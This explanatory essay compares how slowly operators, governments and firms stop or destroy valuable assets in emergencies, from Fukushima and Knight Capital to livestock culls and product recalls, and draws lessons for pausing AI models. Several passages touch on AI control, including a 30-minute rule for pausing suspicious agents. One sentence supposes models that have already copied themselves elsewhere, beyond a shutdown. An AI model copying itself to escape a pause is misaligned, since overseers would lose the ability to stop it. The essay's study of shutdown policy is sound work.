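A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. Without cooling water, the fuel melts. The Fukushima Daiichi plant is on the Japanese coast and has plenty of seawater nearby, but seawater ruins a reactor. As it boils away, it leaves salt that can clog the narrow gaps between the fuel rods, and its chloride corrodes the steel. An owner who pumps in seawater must expect to scrap the reactor, whereas shutting down an oil platform does not destroy it.

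After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) took more than a day to sacrifice Unit 1 of its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

| Time | Unit 1 |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 14:46 | Earthquake; the reactor shuts down automatically |
| About 15:37 | Tsunami floods the plant and cuts off its power |
| 17:12 | The plant manager, Masao Yoshida, tells staff to look into pumping water in through the fire lines or from fire engines |
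| About 19:00 | Fuel damage begins, by TEPCO's later estimate |
| 12 March, about 04:00 | A fire engine starts to inject fresh water |
| 14:54 | Yoshida orders seawater, with the fresh water running out |
| 15:36 | A hydrogen explosion wrecks the hoses laid for it |
| 19:04 | Seawater injection begins |

Within days, newspapers reported that TEPCO had delayed using seawater because it wanted to protect its assets. The suspicion was reasonable. The company had considered seawater by the morning of 12 March but did not use it until the evening. Unit 1 was about to turn 40, but regulators had approved another ten years of operation the month before, so it still had some value.

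The obstacles were severe, however. Inquiries by a government committee, the Japanese parliament and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describe staff working by torchlight and wiring up car batteries to read their gauges. Debris and broken roads blocked the way, aftershocks and tsunami warnings repeatedly drove people back indoors, and radiation was rising. Only one of the plant's three fire engines was usable at Unit 1 at first. A fire engine can inject water only when reactor pressure is low, and for much of the first night it was far too high. When Yoshida ordered seawater injection, the workers had the hoses nearly ready within the hour. The explosion then injured several of them and forced the rest to start again, which explains most of the 4 hours 10 minutes between order and injection.

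The delay of nearly 11 hours between Yoshida's first instruction and the first injection of fresh water is harder to excuse. The emergency manuals did not cover using fire engines to cool a reactor, and the government committee found that no team at the plant considered this its job. The delay came from poor preparation rather than a wish to save the reactor, since fresh water would not have damaged it.

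The plant's managers also believed for most of the first evening that Unit 1's emergency cooling system, which could work without pumps, was running. It had almost stopped when the power failed. Yoshida began to doubt it only shortly before midnight, when a reading showed dangerous pressure in the containment, the steel shell around the reactor. By then the fuel had been overheating for about five hours. So the managers took about eight hours to recognize the problem, and Unit 1 was probably past repair before anyone had to decide whether to sacrifice it. Nobody knew that at the time, and a company could still have hesitated to sacrifice a reactor that it wrongly thought it could save.

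At about 19:25, after seawater had begun flowing into Unit 1, Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO official stationed at the prime minister's office, phoned Yoshida and told him to stop the injection. Head office agreed. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to continue whatever he heard next, then loudly announced a halt so that Tokyo would hear it over the video link. TEPCO did not announce until 26 May that the injection had never stopped.

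Takekuro's reason was political, although people often tell this as a story of a company trying to save its reactor. The prime minister, Naoto Kan, was still discussing with his advisers whether seawater might restart the chain reaction, and Takekuro did not want TEPCO to go ahead without Kan's approval. This makes it better evidence of what happens when an operator must wait for superiors who know less than he does. The episode may not have affected the reactor much, because TEPCO later calculated that a large part of the water from the fire engines had leaked into side pipes instead of reaching the fuel.

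The evidence for the accusation is much stronger at Unit 3. The reactor lost its last working cooling system in the early hours of 13 March. Yoshida's staff prepared a line to inject seawater, but between about 06:30 and 07:00 he took another call from TEPCO people at the prime minister's office. They pointed out that seawater would mean scrapping the reactor and asked him to use fresh water for as long as he could. This time he complied, and his staff switched the hoses to fresh water. They began injecting it at 09:25, ran out at 12:20 and started injecting seawater at 13:12.

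The clearest loss from using fresh water first was the 52 minutes after the tanks ran dry, when no water went into the reactor. Seawater could not have gone in much sooner than the fresh water did, because until about 09:00 the pressure in the reactor was too high for the fire engines to pump against. Later that day, a head office engineer asked over the video link whether Unit 2 could wait for fresh water, since seawater would corrode the reactor and that would be a waste. Yoshida replied that waiting would only lose more time.

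TEPCO staff tried to save the reactors, and they said so at the time. But we can trace only about an hour of delay, at Unit 3, to this motive. At Unit 1, more than 27 hours passed after the loss of power before seawater was injected, mainly because of damage, confusion and lack of preparation. An inquiry with less detailed records might easily have blamed the whole delay on greed.

### Knight Capital and the 97 emails

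Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault in the software that sent its orders to the exchanges turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the software and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator.

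In the days before Knight joined a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, a technician copied new code to seven of Knight's eight order-sending servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no rule that a second person must check. The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg broke a large order into small ones and sent them until a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused an on-off marker that had once activated Power Peg. So when marked orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending small orders to the exchanges, because the counter no longer stopped it once the customer's order was complete.

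Knight had a warning before any of these trades. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who had read and understood one could have fixed the eighth server, or kept Knight out of the new programme for a day, at almost no cost.

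When the market opened, senior staff noticed very quickly that something was wrong. They saw large holdings of shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no automatic alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not easily tell where these trades were coming from.

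Knight's technology staff then looked for the fault while the system went on trading. Since the trouble had started on the day the new code went live, they suspected that code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old Power Peg function on those servers, where marked orders now activated it, so all eight servers were faulty instead of one.

This delay probably came from a lack of procedures rather than reluctance to give something up. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved, and the SEC found that its technicians lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff who have never been told they may disconnect a system will naturally try to repair it. Knight had a strong reason to stop, since $10 million a minute was at stake and the losses fell mainly on the firm itself, though other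 investors also got worse or better prices than they should have. Disconnecting the router would have annoyed customers, but it was reversible and would have destroyed nothing.

The SEC does not say when anyone first proposed disconnecting, so we cannot tell how much of the 45 minutes was spent deciding and how much was spent carrying out the decision. The time of recognition is also ambiguous, because senior staff recognised the harm when the market opened but nobody identified the cause until much later. They seem to have thought they needed to know the cause before acting.

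Knight could have stopped the trading automatically. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when they passed a set limit on profit or loss, but nobody had extended the idea to the whole firm. In October 2011 another Knight desk had lost nearly $7.5 million after it mistakenly used test data in live trading, and the firm responded by fixing that particular system. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, which was small compared with the trading loss. It was the SEC's first case under a rule on such controls (SEC, 2013).

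### Finding the fault while it does damage

Operators in all three accidents had to diagnose a system while it was getting worse. Operators have good reasons to want a diagnosis before stopping anything. Without one, they may stop the wrong part, as Knight did, or stop everything over a trivial fault. Some faults also disappear when the system stops, which makes them harder to find afterwards.

But an operator can often know that a system is doing harm long before knowing why. Knight's managers did not need to understand Power Peg to see that the firm was buying shares it did not want. If they had disconnected the router after five minutes and spent the rest of the day investigating, Knight would have lost about $50 million at the average rate. Stopping would have been a mistake only if a day without the router had cost Knight more than the $400 million saved. That seems very unlikely, because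 the router carried only about one per cent of trading in US-listed shares.

This argument depends on the system having a safe state to stop in. A trading router does nothing once it is disconnected, but a reactor still has to be cooled after it shuts down. At Fukushima the automatic shutdown worked, but the reactors melted down after cooling failed. Piper Alpha was in between, since the crew could stop the wells but could not quickly empty the pipes. Software is usually more like the router. A company can pause an AI model and keep its weights and logs for investigators, so it loses less evidence than the owner of a burning platform would. The exceptions are models that something else depends on continuously, such as one helping to run a hospital or a power grid, and models that have already copied themselves elsewhere.

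Knight's failed repair is a more specific warning for AI companies, because restoring the previous version is a natural first response when a new model misbehaves. This works if the new version caused the trouble. Knight's old code had been harmless when the firm last used it, but other parts of the system had since changed, and nobody had tested the old code with those changes. An older AI model could fail in the same way if it were connected to tools and permissions set up for its successor. Pausing both versions is safer than swapping them, although customers will notice it more.

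A time limit on diagnosis helps only if it is short enough for the speed of the damage. OpenAI's rule gives responders 30 minutes to identify a false alarm before they must pause a suspicious agent. Under the same rule, Knight would have avoided about a third of its loss but still lost some $300 million. On Piper Alpha, a 30-minute limit starting at the first explosion would have expired ten minutes after the gas line burst. When damage happens this fast, the stop has to be automatic, and the company has to accept that it will sometimes shut down a system that is working properly.

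## How fast are infected herds and flocks killed?

Livestock culls are the best-measured case of institutions destroying valuable property, because governments keep good records of them. For more than 1,500 of the farms infected with foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2001, officials logged when the farmer reported sick animals and when the last animal was killed. In culls like these, governments accept that they will kill some healthy animals for the sake of speed.

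Foot-and-mouth is a virus of cattle, sheep and pigs that rarely kills adult animals but cuts their output and closes a country's export markets. An infected herd is worth little, but a healthy herd next door keeps its full price and is killed because of the harm it might do to other people's farms. Its owner is in much the same position as Admiral Gensoul at Mers-el-Kébir.

### How a compulsory cull works

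A cull usually begins when a farmer or the farmer's private vet reports suspected disease. In Britain in 2001, they reported 72% of the infected farms, according to *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), a report by the state auditor, the National Audit Office. A government vet closes the farm to traffic and examines the animals, and the vet or a laboratory confirms the disease. An official then orders the killing of every susceptible animal on the farm. A valuer prices the animals before slaughtermen kill them, and contractors bury, burn or render the carcasses. The state pays the owner the valuation, but in 2001 it paid nothing for lost business, such as the months when a farm stood empty.

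The rules set out in advance what happens to an infected herd, so the decision takes almost no time once the disease is confirmed. Delays come from detecting the disease late and from the work of killing the animals. Ministers still have to decide on measures beyond the infected farm, such as stopping all livestock trade or killing animals not shown to be ill.

### Three days before the standstill

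Officials suspected foot-and-mouth disease at an Essex abattoir on 19 February 2001 and confirmed it the next day. By then at least 57 farms had the virus. The pig farm where the outbreak began had probably been infected for several weeks.

The agriculture ministry banned animal movements around the first sites on 21 February and across the whole country on 23 February. An estimated 62 more farms caught the disease between its confirmation and the national ban, which more than doubled the total. Stopping exports first may have made things worse, because dealers rushed to sell at home the animals they had meant to export. Mark Woolhouse, one of the government's scientific advisers, later told a parliamentary committee that a national ban on 20 February might have shrunk the epidemic by a third to a half. His model was still under development when he gave that figure.

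The ministry had reasons to hesitate. No British government had imposed such a ban before, and the first cases were nearly all in pigs, which travel less than sheep. When the ban came, many people in the livestock trade called it premature because officials had confirmed only five infected sites.

A movement ban costs farmers money and can leave animals stranded without grazing, but it is a suspension that the government can lift the next week. The ministry has since planned to stop all movements as soon as it confirms a first case. It did so in August 2007, when the virus escaped from a laboratory site in Surrey, and the disease reached only eight farms. That outbreak was easier to contain because infected sheep had not been passing through markets for weeks beforehand.

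### From the farmer's report to the last animal

For the first five weeks the ministry had no formal target for killing infected herds. On 23 March it announced that animals on an infected farm were to be killed within 24 hours of the farmer's report, and animals on neighbouring farms within 48 hours of the disease being confirmed on the infected farm. The targets took effect on 27 March, and the National Audit Office compared killing times before and after that date.

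| Share of farms | Before 27 March | From 27 March |
|---|---|---|
| Infected farms cleared within 24 hours | 14% | 51% |
| Infected farms taking more than 48 hours | 52% | 10% |
| Neighbouring farms cleared within 48 hours | 6% | 45% |
| Neighbouring farms taking more than 72 hours | 88% | 37% |

Tao, Probert and colleagues (2021) used the same ministry's farm records in *Causes of delayed outbreak responses and their impacts on epidemic spread*. They put the average time from report to slaughter on infected farms at 2.67 days before the epidemic's peak and 1.46 days from 1 April. The slowest farm took more than 40 days.

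Practical problems, more than reluctance, caused most of the delay. The ministry was short of vets, and until 10 March its rules barred vets who had visited an infected farm from visiting other farms for five days. Large flocks took time to round up. In the epidemic of 1967–68, vets and slaughtermen cleared more than 70% of farms within 24 hours of diagnosis, but those farms held a third as many animals and the disease was mainly in cattle.

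Tao and colleagues found that, over the whole epidemic, every ten extra farms in the queue cut the daily rate of culling by about 13%. Before April, however, culling got faster as the queue grew. They suggest that the early response was slow because officials had not yet grasped how serious the outbreak was. But more vets and equipment were arriving during March, which could produce the same pattern.

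Valuation also caused some delay, because farmers could ask for a particular valuer and waiting for that person sometimes added a day or more. On 22 March the ministry therefore offered standard prices, so that owners could skip the valuation. It expected at least 70% of farmers to accept, but only 4% did. The others hired valuers and treated the standard price as a minimum, which pushed the bill up without saving much time. The ministry dropped the scheme in July.

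From 21 March, a simpler change let vets in the field slaughter animals without permission if they believed them to be infected and could not reach the national control centre within two hours, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2002). A busy telephone line at headquarters could no longer hold up a cull for more than two hours, whereas the managers near Piper Alpha kept pumping oil while they waited to hear from Aberdeen.

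### What faster killing would have saved

An epidemic grows as long as each infected farm passes the virus to more than one other farm before its animals are dead. How many others a farm infects depends on how long it gives off virus, including the days before anyone notices the infection.

Suppose a farm spreads the virus for four days before the farmer reports it. Cutting the delay between report and killing from 2.67 days to 1.46 leaves those four days unchanged, so the whole infectious period falls by only about 18%, from 6.67 days to 5.46. If each farm had been infecting 1.2 others, that reduction would bring the number down to 0.98, and the epidemic would slowly shrink. Starting from 1.5, the number would fall only to 1.23, and the epidemic would keep growing.

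Neil Ferguson, Christl Donnelly and Roy Anderson, epidemiologists at Imperial College London, reached a similar conclusion from real data in *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* (2001). They predicted that killing suspect animals sooner would slow the epidemic, but that rapid control would also need culling or vaccination around each infected farm. Their early worst case, which ministers heard about in March, was roughly 1,000 newly infected farms a day by mid-May. A week later, with better data, the researchers lowered it to about 400.

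After the peak, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson argued in *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies* that the wider culls had been essential and that applying the best measures rigorously and earlier would have made the epidemic much smaller. According to their figures, reported by the National Audit Office, if the ministry had met both targets everywhere from 1 April, 16% fewer farms would have caught the disease and 30% fewer would have lost their animals, sparing more than a million animals. In *Dynamics of the 2001 UK foot and mouth epidemic* (2001), Matt Keeling, Woolhouse and others modelled the epidemic farm by farm and estimated that meeting the targets from the first day would have cut both infected farms and slaughtered animals by 40%. The auditors thought this unrealistic, because the country would have had to keep thousands of vets and slaughtermen idle in normal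 years.

Comparing these numbers with Woolhouse's estimate suggests that delaying the movement ban by three days did at least twice as much damage as missing the killing targets from April onwards. The ratio is rough because the estimates come from different models, but the movement ban, which was cheap and reversible, needed to be quick more than the killing did.

### Did the neighbours' animals have to die?

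The 48-hour target applied to farms where nobody had found any disease. An infected farm typically had up to six neighbours. Modellers had calculated that farms within 1.5 kilometres of an infected one had a 17% chance of catching the virus later, so the ministry had to clear about six farms for each one that would have caught it. The Imperial team thought it too risky to wait and inspect the neighbours instead, because vets would miss some infections.

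In *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) count 2,026 infected farms and 8,570 others where animals were killed as a precaution. About 2,000 of those others were part of a separate cull of sheep within three kilometres of infected farms. They cite later research suggesting that as few as several per cent of the precautionary culls removed any infection.

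Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, attacked the policy as the product of "unvalidated predictive models" and accused its supporters of scientific opportunism. They put the number of animals killed by the epidemic and its control at about ten million. The official figure is a little over six million, but it leaves out many newborn lambs and calves, whose value officials had included in that of their mothers.

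Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) calculated in *Destructive tension* that the movement ban and the killing of infected herds had brought the spread under control seven days before the neighbour cull began. Tests on sheep from the three-kilometre cull found infection in only one flock. If they are right, killing healthy animals on neighbouring farms achieved very little.

The government's chief scientific adviser had already answered an earlier version of this argument. If slaughtermen arrive while a farm's animals are incubating the virus, the animals never show symptoms, so nobody counts the farm as a case. The cull therefore removes from the count some infections that happened before it started, and estimated infections appear to turn down too early. The effect is real, but in his example it moves the turning point by only three days. Longer incubation would move it further, though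 it is hard to tell whether it could account for the whole week.

The best defence of the neighbour cull is a simulation by Tildesley and colleagues. Without that cull, about 13,100 farms lose animals on average in their model, compared with 10,600 in reality. But the range is 9,500 to 16,200, which includes outcomes better than what happened. Woolhouse and Keeling also co-wrote the paper, so it is hardly an independent check on the original modelling.

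Even these defenders think the ministry chose its targets badly. Slaughter teams tended to clear small sheep farms, although large cattle farms carried more risk, and the study estimates that an extra 1,000 to 2,000 farms were lost as a result. Inspecting cattle more often might have been enough, because the disease is easy to see in them. In Wales, vets judged the risk on each farm from the start. Elsewhere, the ministry did not allow similar judgement for cattle and some rare breeds until 26 April, almost four weeks after confirmed cases peaked.

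Haste also produced wrong diagnoses. Early in the epidemic the laboratory took 26 hours on average to return a result, so vets increasingly confirmed the disease by eye. When samples from those farms were tested anyway, 22% came back negative. Some of these farms were probably infected, because the test could miss early cases. But in four of the regional control centres, 150 of 247 "confirmed" farms had no positive result, and each confirmation could also lead to the killing of animals on neighbouring farms.

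The ministry paid many slaughtermen by the animal rather than by the hour. Animal-welfare inspectors said this encouraged the slaughtermen to cut corners and that some stunned animals regained consciousness.

Ministers could reasonably defend the neighbour cull on 23 March, when advisers were warning of exponential growth, but it was harder to defend a month later. A rule that removes local judgement to save time needs a date on which someone must decide whether to renew it.

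### Denmark kills its mink before passing the law

The Danish government acted much faster in November 2020. Officials had first found the coronavirus in farmed mink that June, and by 2 November it had reached 191 farms. Since 1 October the government had been killing infected herds and all herds within 7.8 kilometres of them, which existing law allowed. According to the papers for the meeting that approved this policy, killing every mink in the country would need a new law, and three ministries would prepare the legal basis, but the ministries never did so.

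On 3 November the national infectious-disease institute warned that mink farming posed a significant risk to public health. Some variants of the virus in mink might weaken the coming vaccines. Folketinget's *Beretning om Minkkommissionens beretning* (2022), a Danish parliamentary report that quotes the official inquiry at length, describes how a cabinet committee met by video at 21:30 that evening. The last documents, which dealt with legal authority among other things, went out at 21:24, and the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, did not allow a break to read them. She testified that speed was decisive and that she asked three or four times whether killing all the mink was really necessary. The committee decided to kill them all, including the breeding stock, and she announced the decision the next day.

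The environment and food ministry's notes for its minister, Mogens Jensen, suggested a less final option, in which farmers might keep a small breeding stock through 2021 under special rules. During the meeting, his political adviser texted him to stop him from raising a related plan to let the industry lie dormant, because Frederiksen would call it irresponsible. The inquiry concluded that Jensen never mentioned the plan.

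The inquiry found that by 5 November Jensen knew the government had no authority over healthy herds outside the infected zones. He did not correct the announcement. The next day the food agency sent farmers a letter that they could easily read as an order, and police telephoned them with a script suggesting that the state could force them to comply. The public learned on 8 November that the government lacked this authority, and Parliament passed a law granting it on 21 December.

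By then most of the killing was over. In *Spørgsmål nr. 69 til L 77* (2020), a reply to a parliamentary question, the food ministry (Ministeriet for fødevarer, landbrug og fiskeri) maintains that the authorities killed no healthy mink outside the zones. The owners killed those mink themselves after the announcement.

Danish mink farmers had a financial reason to hurry. The government promised a speed bonus of 20 kroner for every mink killed by a deadline, and later raised it to 30 kroner for those killed by 19 November. DKNyt's *Minkavlere får forhøjet bonus for at slå mink hurtigt ihjel* calculates that a farmer with 10,000 animals could earn 300,000 to 400,000 kroner, depending on the district. Larsen (2020), in *Forlængelse af tempobonus*, acknowledged that the state still had no legal power to pay the bonus when the chief veterinary officer wrote to farmers about extending the deadline.

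Owners could also work faster than officials. In Nordsøposten's *Minkavlere får lov til selv at aflive smittede besætninger*, a farmer said that a government team of 200 killed 5,000 to 6,000 mink a day, about the number four people could kill on his farm. He had a reason to exaggerate because he wanted permission to kill his own mink, but the agency did give owners that permission.

The inquiry called the ministers' announcements grossly misleading. According to DW's *Danish PM 'regrets mistakes' in 2020 mink cull decision* (2022), Frederiksen apologised to the farmers but stood by the decision to kill more than 15 million animals. The inquiry did not judge whether the cull was medically necessary, because Parliament had told it not to. The most worrying variant had probably died out by mid-November, but the institute had also warned that a large mink population could produce new ones, so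 the cull may have been right.

Even so, the government could have followed the advice in its own papers and prepared the law in October, which would have avoided any delay in November. It could also have killed most of the mink and kept a small, isolated breeding stock while it checked the evidence. An AI company could similarly shut down every running copy of a model and lock one copy of the weights away offline. If the alarm proved false, the company would lose some weeks of business but still have the model.

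### Ten months in court for one flock

Four years after the Danish farmers obeyed an order that had no legal force, the owners of an ostrich farm in British Columbia, Canada, fought a valid one for ten months. On 31 December 2024 tests on two dead birds showed avian influenza, and within an hour the Canadian Food Inspection Agency ordered the owners to have the whole flock killed by 1 February. On 31 January a judge suspended the order while the owners challenged it. They lost in May and lost their appeal in August, but the Supreme Court granted another pause in September. On 6 November 2025 the court refused to hear the case, and that evening marksmen began shooting the more than 300 remaining birds.

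The decision to kill the flock took less than an hour, but carrying it out took 310 days. Dozens of birds had died in the first weeks, but the survivors looked healthy, and the owners argued that these birds were immune and valuable for research. The agency's offer of up to 3,000 Canadian dollars a bird did not persuade the owners.

The judges paused the order because killing the ostriches would have made the legal challenge pointless, but they never found the order unlawful. Courts often pause irreversible acts, so an order to suspend something may avoid a delay that an order to destroy it would face. The farm stayed in quarantine throughout. An AI company would have better lawyers than the farm did, and if a government ordered it to delete a model, it could probably keep the weights for at least as long. Public safety would then depend on whether the model stayed switched off during that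 time.

British farmers resisted too, on a smaller scale. Some refused to let slaughter teams in, and the ministry sometimes had to seek a High Court injunction. Many more asked it to reconsider. The ministry never slaughtered animals on about a seventh of the neighbouring farms on its list. Hobby farmers and owners of prime cattle objected most fiercely, perhaps because their animals meant more to them than the market price.

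### Is it the money, the order or the practice?

Hong Kong carried out the quickest large cull, with little rehearsal. In 1997 an avian influenza virus, H5N1, infected 18 people there and killed six. The first died in May, and scientists identified the virus in August, but most of the cases came in November and December. On 28 December the government announced that it would kill every chicken in the territory. Staff started the next day and killed about 1.5 million chickens and other poultry in roughly three days. It had taken months to recognize the virus and decide on a cull, but the killing was fast because the territory was small, each bird was cheap, and residents were dying.

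An outside authority ordered the killing in all these cases, and the time taken ranged from three days to ten months. Taking the decision away from the owner removes one source of reluctance, but officials have their own reasons to hesitate, as the British ministry did over the movement ban.

Compensation seems to help most at the start. The British system depended on farmers to report sick animals, and a farmer who expects no payment has good reason to hide them. The United States Department of Agriculture aims to have poultry flocks killed within 24 hours of a first positive test for avian influenza, though clearing an egg farm with millions of hens can take much longer. It gives owners a stronger incentive to report early by paying for birds that officials have destroyed but not for those the disease has already killed, so an owner who waits loses money every day. It works out the payment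 from standard values, so owners don't have to wait for a valuer as they did in Britain. Since the end of 2024, large farms that have already had one outbreak must also pass a biosecurity audit to qualify for payment in the next.

Compensation can also cause more animals to be killed than intended. In 2001 the British government offered to buy and kill healthy animals that the movement ban had stranded without food or shelter. The government intended the scheme as a last resort, but it paid so well that farmers overwhelmed the agency in charge. The scheme cost £205 million and killed two million animals. Farmers convicted of moving animals illegally could still collect full compensation if slaughter teams later killed their herds.

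Preparation explains much of the British record. The ministry's plans assumed no more than ten infected farms at a time, and they worked where cases were few. In half of the 18 regional control centres, the outbreak was over within two months. An internal review had warned in 1999 that several simultaneous outbreaks could overwhelm the veterinary service, but other work delayed some of the remedies. *Foot and Mouth Review 2007*, Anderson's inquiry into the later outbreak, lists "React with speed and certainty" among its lessons, along with having a legal framework ready. But the National Audit Office's *The government is not sufficiently prepared for the increasing risk* warns that public bodies would probably still struggle with another major outbreak. It puts the cost of the 2001 epidemic at £13.8 billion in 2023–24 prices.

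Compensation would be the hardest of these remedies to copy for AI. A herd has a market price, but a leading model might be worth billions to its owner and has no obvious buyer who could set a fair value. A government that promised to cover the full loss would also be insuring companies against their own carelessness. It could more easily pay for the income lost during a pause. It could also limit payment to companies that reported the problem promptly, much as American officials pay only for birds that are still alive.

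## How long do companies take to recall dangerous products?

Most companies decide for themselves whether to recall a product, so their position is closer to an AI company's than to that of a farmer whom the state orders to cull livestock. When they decide, the product is still selling, the danger falls mainly on customers, and the first evidence is usually a few complaints that might mean nothing. American regulators can order some recalls but seldom do. According to 24x7's *GAO Report Finds FDA Struggles to Meet Medical Device Recall Termination Goals*, manufacturers identified 96% of the 3,934 medical device recalls in a recent congressional audit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered none of the 3,934, and it has used its power to order device recalls only four times since 1990.

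A company also gives up less in a recall than a farmer does in a cull. Most recalled cars go back on the road after a repair, and a shop can stop selling a toy while its maker investigates.

### When the clock starts

Researchers have timed thousands of recalls, but few could tell when the company first knew of the danger. They measure from a date they can find in the records, and the measured delay depends heavily on which date they choose.

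The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process Did Not Always Ensure* (2017) measures how long firms took to begin food recalls after the FDA learned that a product might be hazardous. The auditors examined 30 of 1,557 recalls. Half the firms began within 29 days, but the average was 57 days and the slowest took 303. Two firms acted before the FDA knew anything was wrong. The auditors chose these recalls partly because of warning signs about their timing, and the FDA considers all 30 among its most complex, so ordinary food recalls are probably quicker.

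Recall times varied widely between companies. A smoked-salmon company recalled its fish four days after the FDA told it that samples contained *Listeria*, a dangerous bacterium. A nut-butter company did not agree to a recall until 161 days after the FDA became aware of *Salmonella* in its products, and at least 14 people fell ill. A cheese maker took 81 days to recall all its affected products. Its owner, who later went to prison, had agreed to halt distribution but then had more trays packed and shipped despite knowing about a positive test.

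*Safety hazard and time to recall* (Hora, Bapuji and Roth, 2011) examined 528 American toy recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008, measuring the time from when each toy first went on sale. According to strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, firms that recalled a toy before it had hurt anyone took about 750 days, 150 days longer than firms that acted after an injury or damage. Hora and his colleagues suggest that some firms delay to protect their market value. That may be true, but this measure can't show it, because it includes the time before anyone knew of the fault. Makers have fewer clues to a fault when the toy has hurt nobody, so these recalls would take longer even if firms acted as soon as they found the fault.

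Car makers provide better dates because they tell the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), when they became aware of a defect. *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2022) collected these dates for 2,120 recalls. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) matched them with NHTSA's investigations from 2009 to 2021 and found that car makers took an average of 579 days to issue a recall after becoming aware of a defect.

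This average is the closest thing to a measured decision time in any of the studies, but it probably overstates the delay in a typical recall. It covers only recalls linked to an official investigation, and the spread is larger than the average, so some very slow recalls must be pulling it up. However, the makers themselves report when they became aware of the problem, and a company that has waited too long has a reason to give a late date, which would make the delay look shorter.

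The regulator is slow too. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that auditors who sampled NHTSA investigations from 2018 and 2019 found that preliminary evaluations took 617 days on average, against a target of 120. Damavandi and Astvansh's average for the whole period is only 203 days, so either the agency had slowed down or the auditors' sample was unusually slow. NHTSA's deputy head replied that the agency does not wait for an investigation to close before pressing a manufacturer. The data support this, since the average recall came 164 days before the investigation ended.

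Newer studies cover medical devices that contain AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 such devices, after a median of 458 days on the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that 79 of 182 recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the usual rate. This suggests that faults appear early in use, but it doesn't measure how long the makers knew of them. The FDA gives makers 30 days to report harm, but a BMJ study of about 4.4 million reports found that they often miss the deadline, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025).

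| Product | Sample | Clock starts when | Time to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 30 complex recalls | The FDA learns of a possible hazard | Median 29 days, average 57 |
| Toys | 528 recalls | The toy first goes on sale | About 750 days if nobody was hurt, about 600 otherwise |
| Cars | Recalls linked to an official investigation | The maker becomes aware, by its own account | Average 579 days |
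| AI medical devices | 43 recalled devices | The FDA approves the device | Median 458 days |

### Why dangerous faults can take longer

Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Does it pay to recall your product early?*, found that carmakers took longer to recall cars when the problem was more severe. Satish Jayachandran offers two reasons in Vath (2017), *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*. Serious faults need more investigation, and nobody wants to admit to them, so employees communicate poorly about them within the company.

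*Hazard severity and time to recall* (Muralidharan, Hora and Bapuji, 2022) examined 833 toy recalls over three decades. When the hazard was severe, recalls took longer if the toy was expensive, its design was at fault, or the firm had been through a recall before. The delay for expensive toys is what we would expect if residual value slows companies down. Design faults took longer partly because they are harder to blame on someone else. Muralidharan explains in *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts* that a firm can blame lead paint on an overseas factory, but it has usually designed the toy itself.

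These patterns could reflect companies' reluctance to recall products, but they could also reflect the difficulty of finding the cause, because a design fault is harder to trace than a bad batch of paint. One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether recall timing depends on who sits on the company's board, which should have little effect on how hard a fault is to investigate.

In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, Kaitlin Wowak and her colleagues studied 4,271 medical recalls by 92 listed companies between 2002 and 2013. Companies with women on the board recalled products with the most serious defects 28 days, or 35%, sooner than companies with all-male boards, according to Roddel in *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. Those figures imply that companies with all-male boards took about 80 days and the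 others about 52. Serious recalls came sooner only when the board had at least two women.

The chief executive's ownership share also seems to matter. In a study of 2,144 device recalls described by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, a 2% increase in that share was associated with a 26-day delay. Neither study is an experiment. Boards that appoint more women may differ in other ways, although Wowak's team ran several checks for this, and chief executives with large holdings often run younger or smaller firms. Still, the link between who is in charge and a difference of about a month in recall time suggests that some of the delay is a choice.

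Delaying a recall is often a poor choice even for shareholders. The Illinois researchers found that when a company waited three more weeks to announce a recall, its share price fell nearly twice as far, mainly when the defect was severe. Eilert and her colleagues also found larger losses after longer delays. Slow recalls may simply involve worse products, which could explain the difference.

Companies may delay a recall because they bear only part of the harm their products do, because they hope the problem will turn out to be small, or because they would rather not go first. *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) found that car makers' performance benefited from recalling later than their competitors, though the benefit shrank as the wait grew, and going first had advantages for sales. Another study, summarised by Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, found that 73%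 of car recalls over 48 years came in clusters, with an average of 7.6 recalls following the first. Some of this clustering is harmless, since a car maker that hears of a rival's leaking fuel valve should check its own. But a firm with a recall ready might also hold it back until it can share the bad publicity with other firms.

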